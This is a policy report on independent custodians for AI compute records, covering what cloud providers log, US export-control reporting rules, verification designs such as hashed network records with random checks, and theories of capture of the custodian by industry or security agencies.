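# Independent custodians for AI compute records and the risk of capture

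## Compute records and the case for an outside holder

An independent custodian of compute records is a body outside government and the cloud industry that holds data on who uses large amounts of AI computing power and releases the data only under set rules. Few such bodies exist. Governments want to know who is training the most powerful AI models, and the companies that rent out the chips already hold much of that information. The case for an outside holder is that there are reasons to distrust both governments and these companies with the data.

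Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Engineers measure it in operations (single additions or multiplications) or in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Such an installation costs so much to build that many AI developers rent one from a compute provider such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Compute records are data on who used how much compute, when, where and on which chips. They do not normally include the content of the work.

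### What providers already keep

Cloud companies charge for machines by the hour or second, so they need to log which machines each customer had and for how long. They also need these figures to plan how much capacity to build. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) read the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. They found that providers also collect data to maintain their services, catch fraud, market new products and meet legal duties such as financial record keeping. Providers share some of this data with other firms for fraud and credit checks, with marketing contractors, and with governments that make an enforceable request. A custodian would be one more recipient of data that providers already share, though it might hold a more sensitive combination than most recipients do.

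Heim and colleagues sort the data into five categories. Two of them, readings from whole clusters of machines and readings from single machines, are similar enough to merge, which leaves four levels.

| Level | Contents | Does the provider hold it? | Can a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer identity and payment | Name, billing address, card details, network (IP) addresses, times of access | Yes | Yes, much of it |
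| 2. Usage totals | Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| 3. Technical telemetry | Power draw, traffic between machines, how busy each chip is | Cluster readings yes; single-machine readings at some providers | Yes, probably with a loss of performance |
| 4. Content of the work | Code, training data, model settings | Normally no | The customer controls it |

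Customers guard level 4 most closely, and the largest providers have designed their services to avoid accessing it. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google encrypt customers' data, in some cases with keys that only the customer holds. All three also sell "confidential computing", which processes data in an isolated part of the hardware that the provider's staff cannot read.

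The line between levels 3 and 4 is not sharp, though, because a body that holds telemetry can infer something about the work without seeing code or data. A large training run keeps its chips steadily busy, moves data between machines in recognisable patterns and exchanges little with the outside internet. Software can learn to detect these signs. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on readings from an MIT research cluster, that told AI workloads apart across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, and others that did about as well on different computing tasks using power draw alone. They doubt that classifiers would be as accurate in commercial data centres, where hardware and software vary more, and point out that even a 5% error rate may be too high if an error means a false report to a regulator.

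### What a government has asked for

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, published a draft rule that shows which fields officials wanted reported. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) covered American providers whose foreign customers might train a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. A provider that knew of such a deal would have had 15 days to report it.

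Most of the fields belonged to level 1. The Bureau wanted the customer's name and any other names it traded under, its ultimate owner, its address, email and telephone number, and its means of payment, including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet. It also wanted the IP addresses used to access or administer the account, with the date and time of each access. The level 2 fields were the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the model of the chip. The Bureau listed no telemetry, code or training data. Two other fields fit none of the four levels: the policies for protecting the finished model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and any security breach in the previous four years that had exposed weights or source code.

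The list was open-ended, because after receiving a report the Bureau could request more information on "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". Lu sees another way it could have grown. Whether providers had to report depended on what a model might be capable of, and in her reading the draft left open who would judge this and how. Nobody can judge it from chip-hours, so the duty might have pushed providers to look at content they promise not to read. That worry may be somewhat overstated, since the Bureau planned to publish technical conditions for such models and said these might include a compute threshold.

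*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, lists the proposed rule as not enacted. In January 2025, the Trump administration revoked the executive order behind the part of the rule on AI reporting.

Officials remained interested in who rents compute. The Bureau had treated rented computing power as outside export controls since 2009, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in a third country. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, cites reports that Chinese firms may rent the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and estimates that this would raise China's access to advanced compute by about 60%.

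In November 2026 the Bureau narrowed the gap with a separate export-control rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Data centres and chip exporters must now collect what is also level 1 information by investigating their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, so on this subject, at least, the trade regulator is barely separate from the security side of government.

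### An invented record

Suppose that a customer rents 20,000 chips from one provider for 90 days. That makes 20,000 × 90 × 24 = 43.2 million chip-hours. Suppose also that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and that the customer achieves 40% of this speed on average, a share that engineers call utilisation. Then the total is

43.2 million × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

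The level 1 record contains the customer's legal name, owner and bank account, and the addresses from which its engineers log in. Level 2 contains the chip type, the chip count and the dates. Level 3 contains the 40% figure and a traffic pattern typical of training. Only the customer holds the level 4 record.

Whether the customer crossed the reporting threshold depends on the 40% utilisation figure. The revoked executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. At full speed the 20,000 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 in 90 days, so someone who sees only levels 1 and 2 can conclude that the customer might have crossed the threshold. Telemetry is needed to see that it did not. It would have crossed at about 64% utilisation. The result also depends on the assumed speed of the chip. Heim and colleagues estimate that 60,000 H100 chips running for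 90 days at 34% utilisation would perform 10^26 operations, but at 10^15 operations a second per chip and the same utilisation, the total would be about 1.6 × 10^26. Whoever chooses the assumptions therefore has some influence over which training runs count as large.

Different readers would want the record for different reasons. A rival company, for example, could use it to estimate its competitor's spending without seeing any code. At an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, the total would be about $86 million. The rival could also get some idea of when to expect a new model from the end date, and of how ambitious the model is from the chip count.

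A regulator would want to know the total compute used and the legal person behind it. If the model later caused harm, the record would help investigators find out who trained it and when. A regulator that wanted only national trends could do without the name.

A foreign spy agency would probably value the login data most. Addresses with dates and times show where and when the engineers work, and perhaps which accounts have administrator rights. The agency could use this to start a list of people to recruit or hack. The draft rule's fields on weight protection and past breaches would also help it understand the defences. A domestic agency might use the same log to find out whether a company under sanctions is behind the customer, or to watch a customer on whom it has no warrant.

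### Why not leave the records with providers or government?

The cheapest arrangement would be to leave the records with the compute provider. Heim and colleagues favour something close to this for detailed data. In many cases, the provider would keep the records and hand them over only under existing legal powers, while regulators might require reports on very large training runs. This has the advantage of creating no new store of sensitive data.

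Compute providers have a conflict of interest, because few would want to report a customer that spends $86 million in a quarter. Providers often have closer ties to their customers as well. Heim and colleagues mention Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. An AI company that owns its data centres is both the customer and the record keeper. The Bureau foresaw a version of the problem in its 2024 draft, which gives the example of an American company that invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for using its computers. The American company would have had to report on a firm it had a stake in.

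Even an honest provider sees only its own part of the market. If the customer in the example took 10,000 chips from each of two providers, each provider would record about 3.1 × 10^25 operations and neither would know the total. Heim and colleagues warn about this kind of splitting and compare it to money launderers breaking a large bank transfer into small ones.

A government agency that received every provider's records could add them up, but it would then hold a register of everyone who does serious AI work. Lu thinks that US law probably permits mandatory reporting of routine figures such as processing power and training time, but that compelled access to customers' encrypted content may be an unconstitutional search. There is also a fear that data collected for AI safety will reach the police and the intelligence services. The 2024 draft gives this fear some support. Before exempting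 a provider from the draft's customer-identification rules, the Commerce Secretary was to consult the heads of the defence, justice and homeland security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. One factor in the decision was how far the provider had volunteered forensic information to law enforcement.

A single government database of large AI customers could also leak. It would attract foreign intelligence services, and customers abroad would have little reason to trust it. An outside custodian's database would be just as attractive to thieves too, and the custodian's security budget would probably be smaller. The argument for a custodian therefore has to rest on its incentives and on limits to what it may collect and release.

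### Three designs, four tasks

The outside holder could be an audit firm that a provider hires or a regulator assigns to inspect the records and sign an opinion on them. In the example, the firm would look at the provider's chip logs and certify that 6.2 × 10^25 is a fair estimate, perhaps without passing on the customer's name. The Bureau considered a modest form of this when it asked for comments on whether providers should undergo third-party or internal audits of their customer checks.

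A clearinghouse receives reports from many companies and passes them to authorised recipients. Having those reports together would let it match the two halves of a split training run. It would also mean that the clearinghouse holds far more information than an auditor who visits one provider at a time, so a single bad release would do more damage.

In a data trust, trustees control access to the data and owe duties to named beneficiaries, who might be the compute customers, the general public or both. The choice matters because trustees who answer to customers have grounds to fight a police request that trustees who answer to the public might grant. The designs can also overlap. For example, a clearinghouse could have trustees on its board and pay an audit firm to test the reports it receives.

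Any custodian must receive records, check them, keep them and release them. Without a fixed format, a deadline and some legal duty to report, providers will send what suits them. To check a record, the custodian has to compare it with something the provider cannot easily adjust to match, such as invoices that customers have paid or meter readings from the electricity supplier. Otherwise it is only storing the provider's claims. Keeping records includes securing them and also deleting some of them, because a deleted login history cannot leak. Releasing them means deciding how much detail each user gets, so that a regulator might see the customer's name and the total while an economist sees only a national sum. An audit firm's expertise lies mainly in checking, and a data trust's mainly in controlling release, so a body built on either model alone would probably be weak at some of these tasks.

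The custodian can also fail by falling under someone's influence. Industry capture means it serves the companies whose data it holds, by withholding records, softening findings or failing to check what the companies report. Agency capture means it serves security or police agencies, by releasing more than its rules allow. Either can happen in small ways. With the invented record, a custodian captured by industry could accept the provider's 40% without asking for a meter reading. A custodian captured by an agency could attach the login addresses to a reply that should have contained only the total.

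## Proposed designs and third parties already in the role

Several of the more detailed proposals for checking on AI compute have no central custodian. They leave the records with the company that runs the chips and try to make it hard for that company to lie. Testing laboratories and consultants working under US export rules already check some exports and overseas deployments of American chips. The consultants' terms of work, in particular, are hard to find out.

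### Leaving the records with whoever runs the chips

In the simplest proposal, made by Heim, Fist and colleagues in 2024, the compute provider keeps the detailed records and acts as an intermediary between AI developers and the regulator. The later export-control rule on remote access to chips also relies on data centres to investigate their own customers, so the provider is still the default record keeper. The provider is also the only source for most of the figures, which is a problem if it wants to misreport them.

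In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a harder case, in which two or more states, possibly rivals, have agreed on rules for AI and each wants evidence that the others are following them. The group, which includes Heim, interviewed 18 experts and looked only at compute use on the scale of thousands of AI chips for several months. A verifier has to confirm that an operator really ran the work it declared, and rule out undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

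The report describes six layers of evidence. One comes from security features inside the chips. Two come from devices outside them: network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power draw. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues want each layer to be able to verify compliance by itself, so that a state that defeats one would still have to get past the other five.

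Small clusters of computers that both sides can physically guard would analyze the confidential data from the taps and sensors. This is closer to joint custody than to custody by an independent institution. Intelligence agencies supply one of the six layers. A treaty verifier can treat these agencies as a source, but a domestic custodian would have to treat them as a possible threat to its independence.

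Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose secrets and concentrate information and power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. In 2025 they thought that cheats could probably still get round the chip and device layers, and that whistleblower programmes were much closer to ready. A custodian that opened soon might therefore learn more from staff willing to talk than from instruments.

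### Sealed records and random checks

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* develops the network-tap idea in much more detail. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and Cankaya invites experts to find its mistakes. In this design, the data centre operator keeps the plain records and gives the verifier only hashes of them.

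A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a different one. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file, or find a second file that matches it. The operator can therefore commit itself to a record without revealing it by handing over the record's hash.

1. A simple device on the network cable reads all traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside, and computes a hash of each chunk. It does not interpret what the traffic contains.
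2. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits in two, so the operator and the verifier receive identical copies. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the device has not smuggled anything out.
3. The operator stores the traffic, or keeps what it needs to reproduce it exactly. It also writes a manifest, which is a list of what it claims each stretch of hashes corresponds to.
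4. At any later date the verifier can pick hashes at random and demand the records behind them. The operator loads those records into an isolated set of computers inside its own building.
5. Each side has its own trusted system there. Both systems check the records against the hashes and the manifest, and then run the AI job again to see whether it gives the same output. They also screen the job for breaches of the agreed rules, such as the use of a model that is not on an approved list.
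6. If the two systems agree, a short result goes to both parties. When nothing is wrong, it may contain no more than the hashes that they checked.

An operator fails outright if it cannot produce a record or produces one that does not match its hash. If the rerun gives a different output, the cause may be a lie or a technical fault, so someone has to investigate. If the two systems give different results, no result leaves the building and an investigation begins.

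The checks can be sparse because an operator who cheats has to escape all of them. If one in every thousand of an operator's recorded jobs breaks the rules, the chance that 3,000 random checks all miss is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The underlying argument, which Cankaya borrows from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, is that cheating stops being worthwhile once the probability of detection, multiplied by the penalty for being caught, exceeds the expected gain. The 5% figure only covers jobs that pass through the tap, and it assumes that the checking software correctly identifies violations. Jobs on hidden chips leave no hash, so the design also needs guards, inspections and continuous monitoring of who enters the building.

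The verifier in this design receives much less information than a clearinghouse but can check much more. In the case of the invented record from the previous section, a thief who broke into the verifier's database would find strings of characters and no login addresses. The checks still cover the level 4 data, the content of the work, which a custodian of ordinary compute records would never see. Cankaya wants checks on this content because totals, such as the number of operations in a training run, reveal little about whether a determined state is complying with rules on how it may build and use its models.

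The scheme puts customers' privacy at risk because the operator has to keep their traffic, or be able to regenerate it, including what people typed into the AI system and what it answered. Large cloud providers have worked to avoid seeing such material. Cankaya also assumes, as a worst case, that the operator's government and all its domestic companies are colluding. This is reasonable for a treaty between rivals, since the task is to protect one country's secrets from another, but it leaves customers with no protection from their own government. Police with a warrant could demand the plain records from the operator, which would hold more of them because of the scheme.

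A domestic custodian could use a lighter version. Each night the provider would send it a hash of that day's usage log, and the custodian would occasionally ask to see a few days in full. This would stop a provider from quietly rewriting last quarter's log after an accident. It would not show that the log was accurate when the provider wrote it, which is why Cankaya puts a separate device on the cable. Anyone could identify a short record by hashing a list of company names and looking for a match, so the provider would have to mix a secret random number into each record before hashing it. The custodian also could not add ordinary hashes together, so if a customer split a training run between two providers, the halves would look unrelated until both providers opened their logs.

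Cankaya leaves the institutional questions mostly open, including who the verifier is and where it is located. The draft treats the conduct of an investigation as partly political and out of scope. One of its example rules would have developers lodge hashes of their models with "at least one independent governing body", which would be a custodian only in a very limited sense. The draft's only guidance on money is that the equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

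### Private bodies with a government licence

Another approach keeps the outside institution and has government license it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes that government authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify AI developers that choose to take part. A certified developer would get some protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Fathom, an American nonprofit, promotes a related model under the name "independent verification organisations".

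These bodies would judge how developers manage risk. They would have good reason to ask for compute records to check whether a developer had declared all its large training runs, although holding those records is not their main purpose. The licence is useful because government can withdraw it from a body that becomes too lenient. It is less clear what would stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, particularly if they also pay its fees.

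### The consultant in Saudi Arabia

The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal already holds something like the checker's post at one site. In a footnote to *Verifying the Stack* (2026), its paper recommending policy on American AI exports, the firm discloses that it is the "Third-Party Security Consultant" for part of the supercomputer Shaheen III, with the US Commerce Department's approval. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia owns the machine, and took ownership of the chips in October 2025 under the conditions of a US export licence, according to TechAfrica News (2025).

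The GPU partition of Shaheen III has 2,800 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to KAUST's user guide, *Shaheen III GPU Partition* (2026). At the speed and utilisation assumed for the invented record, they would need nearly three years to perform 10^26 operations. The machine is fairly small for one with its own consultant, and the arrangement is not evidence that one firm could monitor a site with hundreds of thousands of chips.

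Alvarez & Marsal does not disclose who pays it for this work or which of the university's records it sees. The paper describes firms in this role as taking part from the design of a deployment through to its operation, so they may end up checking controls they helped to design. Alvarez & Marsal's team also helped to design and build the compliance system of another large user of American chips, the Emirati AI company G42, while at a different firm. The paper recommends making third-party oversight a permanent part of the export regime, and tells readers to weigh its analysis with the firm's interest in mind. It leaves accreditation, conflicts of interest and liability as open questions, although the firm is already doing this work.

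KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) gives some idea of what there is to check. It covers two of the university's other systems, the part of Shaheen III that runs on ordinary processors and a smaller cluster called IBEX, both of which are under US export controls. For the Shaheen part, an outside organisation must register before its staff can apply for accounts. The university checks users and organisations against the US government's list of restricted parties, bans military and intelligence work, and disables any account that has been idle for more than 60 days. Project leaders must submit a report at least every three months describing everything they have done on the machine.

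These records combine identities with written accounts of the work, so they reveal more than a cloud company's billing data. The university collects and keeps them, and decides who gets in. If the GPU part works in a similar way, the consultant is an auditor of someone else's records, not their custodian.

Less public information is available about larger Gulf deployments. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and the Saudi company Humain could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, on condition that they meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) proposes publicising these requirements, which suggests that they were still not public in January 2026.

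G42 describes its compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, as a secure computing framework that it developed under the guidance of the US and Emirati governments. The company also plans to track compute use cryptographically across its regulated clusters, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*. The resulting records could be good, but they would still be G42's own, in a system that two governments helped to shape.

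### Testing laboratories on published terms

Official terms are available for one kind of third party, the laboratories that test chips before export to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the Bureau would refuse exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, and replaced it with case-by-case review. One condition is that an independent laboratory reviews every shipment before it leaves the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter has declared. The laboratory may test a sample, but it must choose the sample itself.

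The independence rules are fairly strict. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export except its testing fee. The certificate goes to the exporter, who submits it to the Bureau.

The rule does less to protect a laboratory that displeases the exporter or the Bureau. The exporter picks the laboratory and presumably pays it, so a laboratory that fails too many shipments may lose business. The Bureau can revoke a laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason", and the rule sets out no appeal. Revocation also suspends the case-by-case policy for every exporter that uses the laboratory, until the exporter names a new one, so a laboratory that displeased the Bureau could lose all its customers for this work at once. A laboratory has little room to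 do favours when it measures a chip's speed, because a second laboratory can repeat the test. The same terms would be much more worrying for a body that had to decide whether a training run looked suspicious, or whether to give the Bureau a customer's login history.

The rule also requires information about users, but this comes from the exporter rather than the laboratory. The exporter has to list the intended remote customers that are located in China and six other countries, or have parent companies there, and it relies on the buyer of the chips for the names. No independent party has to check this list. The Bureau says only that it will confirm the relevant elements of an exporter's certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. The independent laboratory therefore checks the facts that are easiest to measure, while the Bureau remains responsible for the harder task of checking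 who uses the chips.

### Approval without an outside checker

American policy may be moving away from outside checkers for friendly countries. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a rule that lets Emirati government agencies and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security itself approves companies case by case, based on national security, foreign policy and the applicant's record of compliance. Two Emirati AI companies are already approved, but they must reapply if they do not "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027.

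This matters for the consultant's role because the conditions at KAUST are attached to an export licence. If a company needs no licence, the Bureau would need some other way to make it accept an outside checker. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, predicts that the Emirati rule will become the template for other partner countries. It also reports that the head of the Bureau told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer plans to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden-era framework for chip exports worldwide. A replacement would have been an obvious place to define the consultant's duties for everyone.

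| Arrangement | Who holds the data? | Who checks it? | Who may ask for it? | Who pays? | Missing or unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers as intermediaries (proposal) | The provider | Mainly the provider | Government, under legal powers or a reporting duty | Presumably the provider | A view of training runs split between providers |
| Six layers (proposal) | Jointly guarded clusters, for analysis | The treaty states | The treaty states | Governments or philanthropists, for the research | Much of the technology |
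| Hashes and random checks (proposal) | The operator; the verifier has hashes only | Two systems, one trusted by each side | The verifier, for samples | Unspecified | Who the verifier is and how it investigates |
| Licensed private bodies (proposal) | Unspecified for compute records | The licensed body | Unspecified for compute records | Probably the developers | Whether they would see compute records |
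| Consultant at KAUST (in place) | Apparently the university | A consulting firm | Presumably the Commerce Department | Undisclosed | Public terms for access and reporting |
| G42's compliance system (in place) | G42 | G42; outside checks undisclosed | Presumably the US government | Presumably G42 | The reporting requirements |
| Chip-testing laboratories (in the January 2026 rule) | The exporter and the Bureau receive the certificate | The laboratory | The Bureau | Presumably the exporter | An appeal against removal; any check on usage |

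## What theory predicts about capture by industry and by security agencies

The laboratories that test chips for export depend on exporters for their fees and on the Bureau of Industry and Security for permission to work. A custodian of compute records would probably have the same two dependencies. Economists have studied capture by industry since the 1970s, usually in government regulators. They have written much less about capture by security agencies, so predictions about it are mostly extrapolation.

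### Concentrated stakes

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He attributed this to unequal stakes. By his figures, American quotas on imported oil cost the country at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per person at the time. Few voters would study oil policy to save $25 a year, while refiners had good reason to spend heavily on keeping the quotas.

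Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His second test, on occupational licensing, gave weaker results. An essay in ProMarket, written fifty years after Stigler's article, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

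The economist Sam Peltzman broadened the theory in 1976 to include officials who weigh several competing groups and sometimes decide against business. He has since pointed out that even useful regulation can favour large firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies, for example, can afford the fixed cost of proving a drug safe more easily than small ones can. The largest cloud companies might welcome a compute custodian whose reporting format was expensive to adopt, as long as the custodian did not check their reports very closely.

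Each member of the public would gain a little from honest compute records, while a few providers and AI developers would lose a lot. Stigler thought it was pointless to preach to regulators facing this imbalance. He wanted to change their political support and reward them for something other than their services to the industry.

### A supervisor that can stay silent

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988 working paper; revised version published 1991) shows how such rewards might work. Its model has a firm, an agency that supervises it, and Congress. The firm's costs may be low or high, and Congress does not know which. A low-cost firm would like to pass as a high-cost one, because Congress would then pay it more than it needs. The agency sometimes finds proof of the true cost. It cannot forge proof, but it can claim that it found nothing.

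If the proof would cost the firm an amount S, the firm will spend up to S to keep the agency quiet. Favours are an inefficient way to pay someone, though. To give the agency a dollar's worth of benefit, the firm has to spend 1 + λ dollars, where λ reflects things like legal risk and the awkwardness of paying in future jobs instead of cash. Congress can keep the agency honest by paying it a bonus B for proof, as long as

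(1 + λ) × B ≥ S.

If a compute provider would gain $5 million from a hidden finding and λ is 1, the bonus has to be at least $2.5 million. If the law blocked most ways of returning a favour, raising λ to 4, $1 million would be enough.

Congress can also reduce S. In the model, it does this by rewarding the firm less for cutting costs. This makes it less profitable to pass as a high-cost firm, but a firm that does have high costs also tries less hard to lower them. The equivalent for compute is to make duties rise gradually with the size of the training run. If heavy duties begin at exactly 10^26 operations, a few percentage points in the utilisation estimate could be worth millions to a developer. Gradual duties would reduce what a developer gains from a favourable estimate, but they would also burden some smaller training runs.

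Bonuses look riskier for a compute custodian than for the agency in the model, because some of the custodian's evidence would be less conclusive. A signed meter reading is fairly strong proof, but the judgement that a traffic pattern looks like training is open to argument. A custodian that earned money from each finding might report too many.

### The arithmetic of a paid custodian

In a simpler example, the provider pays the custodian directly. It brings the custodian $0.5 million in profit a year and would stay for ten years, so the relationship is worth $5 million before discounting. The provider will leave unless the custodian signs a report with a utilisation figure that both know is too low. If someone exposes the false report, it will cost the custodian $40 million in fines, damages and lost business.

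If the chance of exposure is 5%, the checker's expected loss from shading its report is $2 million, which is less than it stands to gain. The expected loss rises to $8 million at a 20% chance, and it exceeds the gain once the chance is above 12.5%. Cankaya uses the same comparison to decide how often to check a data centre operator.

| Case | Gain from shading | Chance of exposure | Cost if exposed | Expected loss | Does shading pay? |
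|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $5m | 5% | $40m | $2m | Yes |
| Better detection | $5m | 20% | $40m | $8m | No |
| Better detection, but the custodian has only $10m to lose | $5m | 20% | $10m | $2m | Yes |
| Starting case, but the provider might stay anyway (50%) | $2.5m | 5% | $40m | $2m | Yes, barely |
| Ten false reports, each with a 5% risk | $5m | 40% | $40m | $16m | No |

The third case is a real worry for a small nonprofit, because a fine larger than its assets adds no deterrence. The last case shows that the result depends heavily on whether the 5% applies to each report or to the whole relationship. Discounted at 10% a year, the client is worth only about $3.1 million today, which lowers the break-even chance of exposure to below 8%.

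The example treats the custodian as a single calculating person. In a real firm, a partner whose bonus depends on one client might gain from a false report that ruins everyone else. Some people would refuse to sign at any price, and others would make a series of small concessions without thinking of the result as false. The example also ignores honest mistakes, which an investigator may find hard to tell from lies.

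Reducing the $5 million is probably the most promising change. If the provider could neither choose nor dismiss the custodian, the custodian would lose little by refusing, and even a small chance of exposure might keep it honest. Researchers tested a version of this arrangement with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Inspectors who hope for a job

Capture also depends on the individuals who do the checking, and it seems to take more than one form. Makkai and Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) found three kinds of captured attitude among Australian nursing home inspectors. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with homes' problems in meeting standards, and some were not tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Identification with the industry and sympathy for homes'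 problems were associated with hopes of getting an industry job later.

These attitudes explained little about how tough the inspectors were in practice. Makkai and Braithwaite conclude that capture depends more on the situation than on a person's career history, and they consider restrictions on hiring from or into the industry a flawed policy. This is some evidence against raising λ with an employment ban, although nursing home inspectors differ greatly from specialists in chip telemetry.

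Research has found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave. A custodian could therefore become more lenient over the years even if none of its staff changed their views.

### How AI companies influence policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make capture more likely: fast innovation, an information gap between industry and regulators, and concentrated resources. AI has all three. A custodian could narrow the information gap, but only if its staff could interpret the records without the providers' help.

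*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how AI companies try to use their advantage in information. It examined 2,664 public comments on 40 sets of proposed rules and requests for information about AI from US federal agencies. The comments gave little support for the worry about "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by submitting large amounts of technical material. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society and government bodies cited more research and law. However, a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of all self-citations.

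But public comments are only one channel of influence. Tran and colleagues counted the evidence that commenters supplied but did not measure its effect on decisions. They also cite earlier research in which well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. A custodian would settle many details in private, such as which power readings a provider must supply and how often, and rival groups would have less opportunity to answer the provider's arguments about them.

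Dean Ball, who proposed the system of licensed private certifiers, is less worried about capture by AI companies. He argues that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from the many professions and industries that AI threatens. Some of these groups might also be interested in compute records. For example, a newspaper suing an AI developer over the use of its articles would want to know when the developer trained each model.

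### When the captor is a security agency

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture in terms of the regulated industry, but treats this as a convenient shorthand and acknowledges that other interests can capture a regulator. A security agency would be an unusual captor because it can give legal orders. A custodian that hands over exactly what a valid order requires is following its rules. Capture begins when it adds fields that the order did not mention, or complies with a doubtful order to avoid legal fees and a loss of goodwill.

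Secrecy orders make this kind of capture easier. If the custodian may not tell the customer about a request, nobody is likely to find out that it released too much. If the chance of exposure fell to 1%, for example, the expected loss from a $40 million penalty would be $0.4 million. A contract with the agency that earned the custodian $0.5 million in a single year would outweigh that loss. The agency might pay the custodian to analyse national trends in compute use.

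Security clearances create a less obvious dependence on the government. The custodian would probably need a few cleared employees to read secret requests and warnings about foreign hackers. The government that makes the requests also grants the clearances, and an employee who loses one may lose their job. Capture theory allows for this kind of pressure. Carpenter and Moss mention models without bribery, in which a regulator wants to serve the public but fears political or legal retaliation.

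Staff exchange with security agencies could work much as it does with industry. Many people who know how to protect a sensitive database have worked in defence or intelligence, and some will want to go back. The Australian result on hoped-for jobs might apply to them. A former analyst might also see a broad request as routine. That would be close to what Carpenter and Moss call cultural capture, where regulators come to think like the people they deal with.

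A custodian's leniency towards an agency is harder to judge than its leniency towards a provider, because the agency may have a good reason for requesting records, such as a suspected breach of sanctions. The custodian's written release rules are therefore a more practical standard than a general sense of the public interest, provided that the agencies did not write the rules.

### Do the two pressures cancel out?

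Industry and the security agencies may not hold each other in check, because they would often try to influence different decisions. Providers usually want less disclosure and agencies want more, but providers care a great deal about what the custodian checks and reports, while agencies care about what it releases to them. A single reply to an agency could therefore show both kinds of capture, if it included a utilisation figure the custodian had not checked and login addresses it had no authority to release.

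Laffont and Tirole found that pressures from several groups "may compound rather than cancel". In one version of their model, the firm's factory pollutes and local residents want it to produce less. Both groups can gain if the agency hides proof of the firm's costs from Congress. The firm benefits from hiding proof that its costs are low. The residents benefit when the hidden proof shows high costs, because Congress orders less production when it is unsure of the costs. The better organised the residents are, the more excess profit the firm keeps.

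A provider and an agency could similarly both have reason to support a rule that keeps the custodian's log of releases secret. The agency would want to hide an excessive release from the custodian's overseers, and the provider might want to hide it from its customers.

This result has limits. Consumers who want more production have no power in the model, because they gain from disclosure. The result may also reverse if Congress can shut down a high-cost firm, since a low-cost firm then gains nothing by pretending its costs are high. An overseer might copy this by treating an unverified compute report as a failed one, which would leave the provider with little reason to pay for silence. Laffont and Tirole also describe a case where nobody can prove the claims involved and Congress can usefully set one interest group against another.

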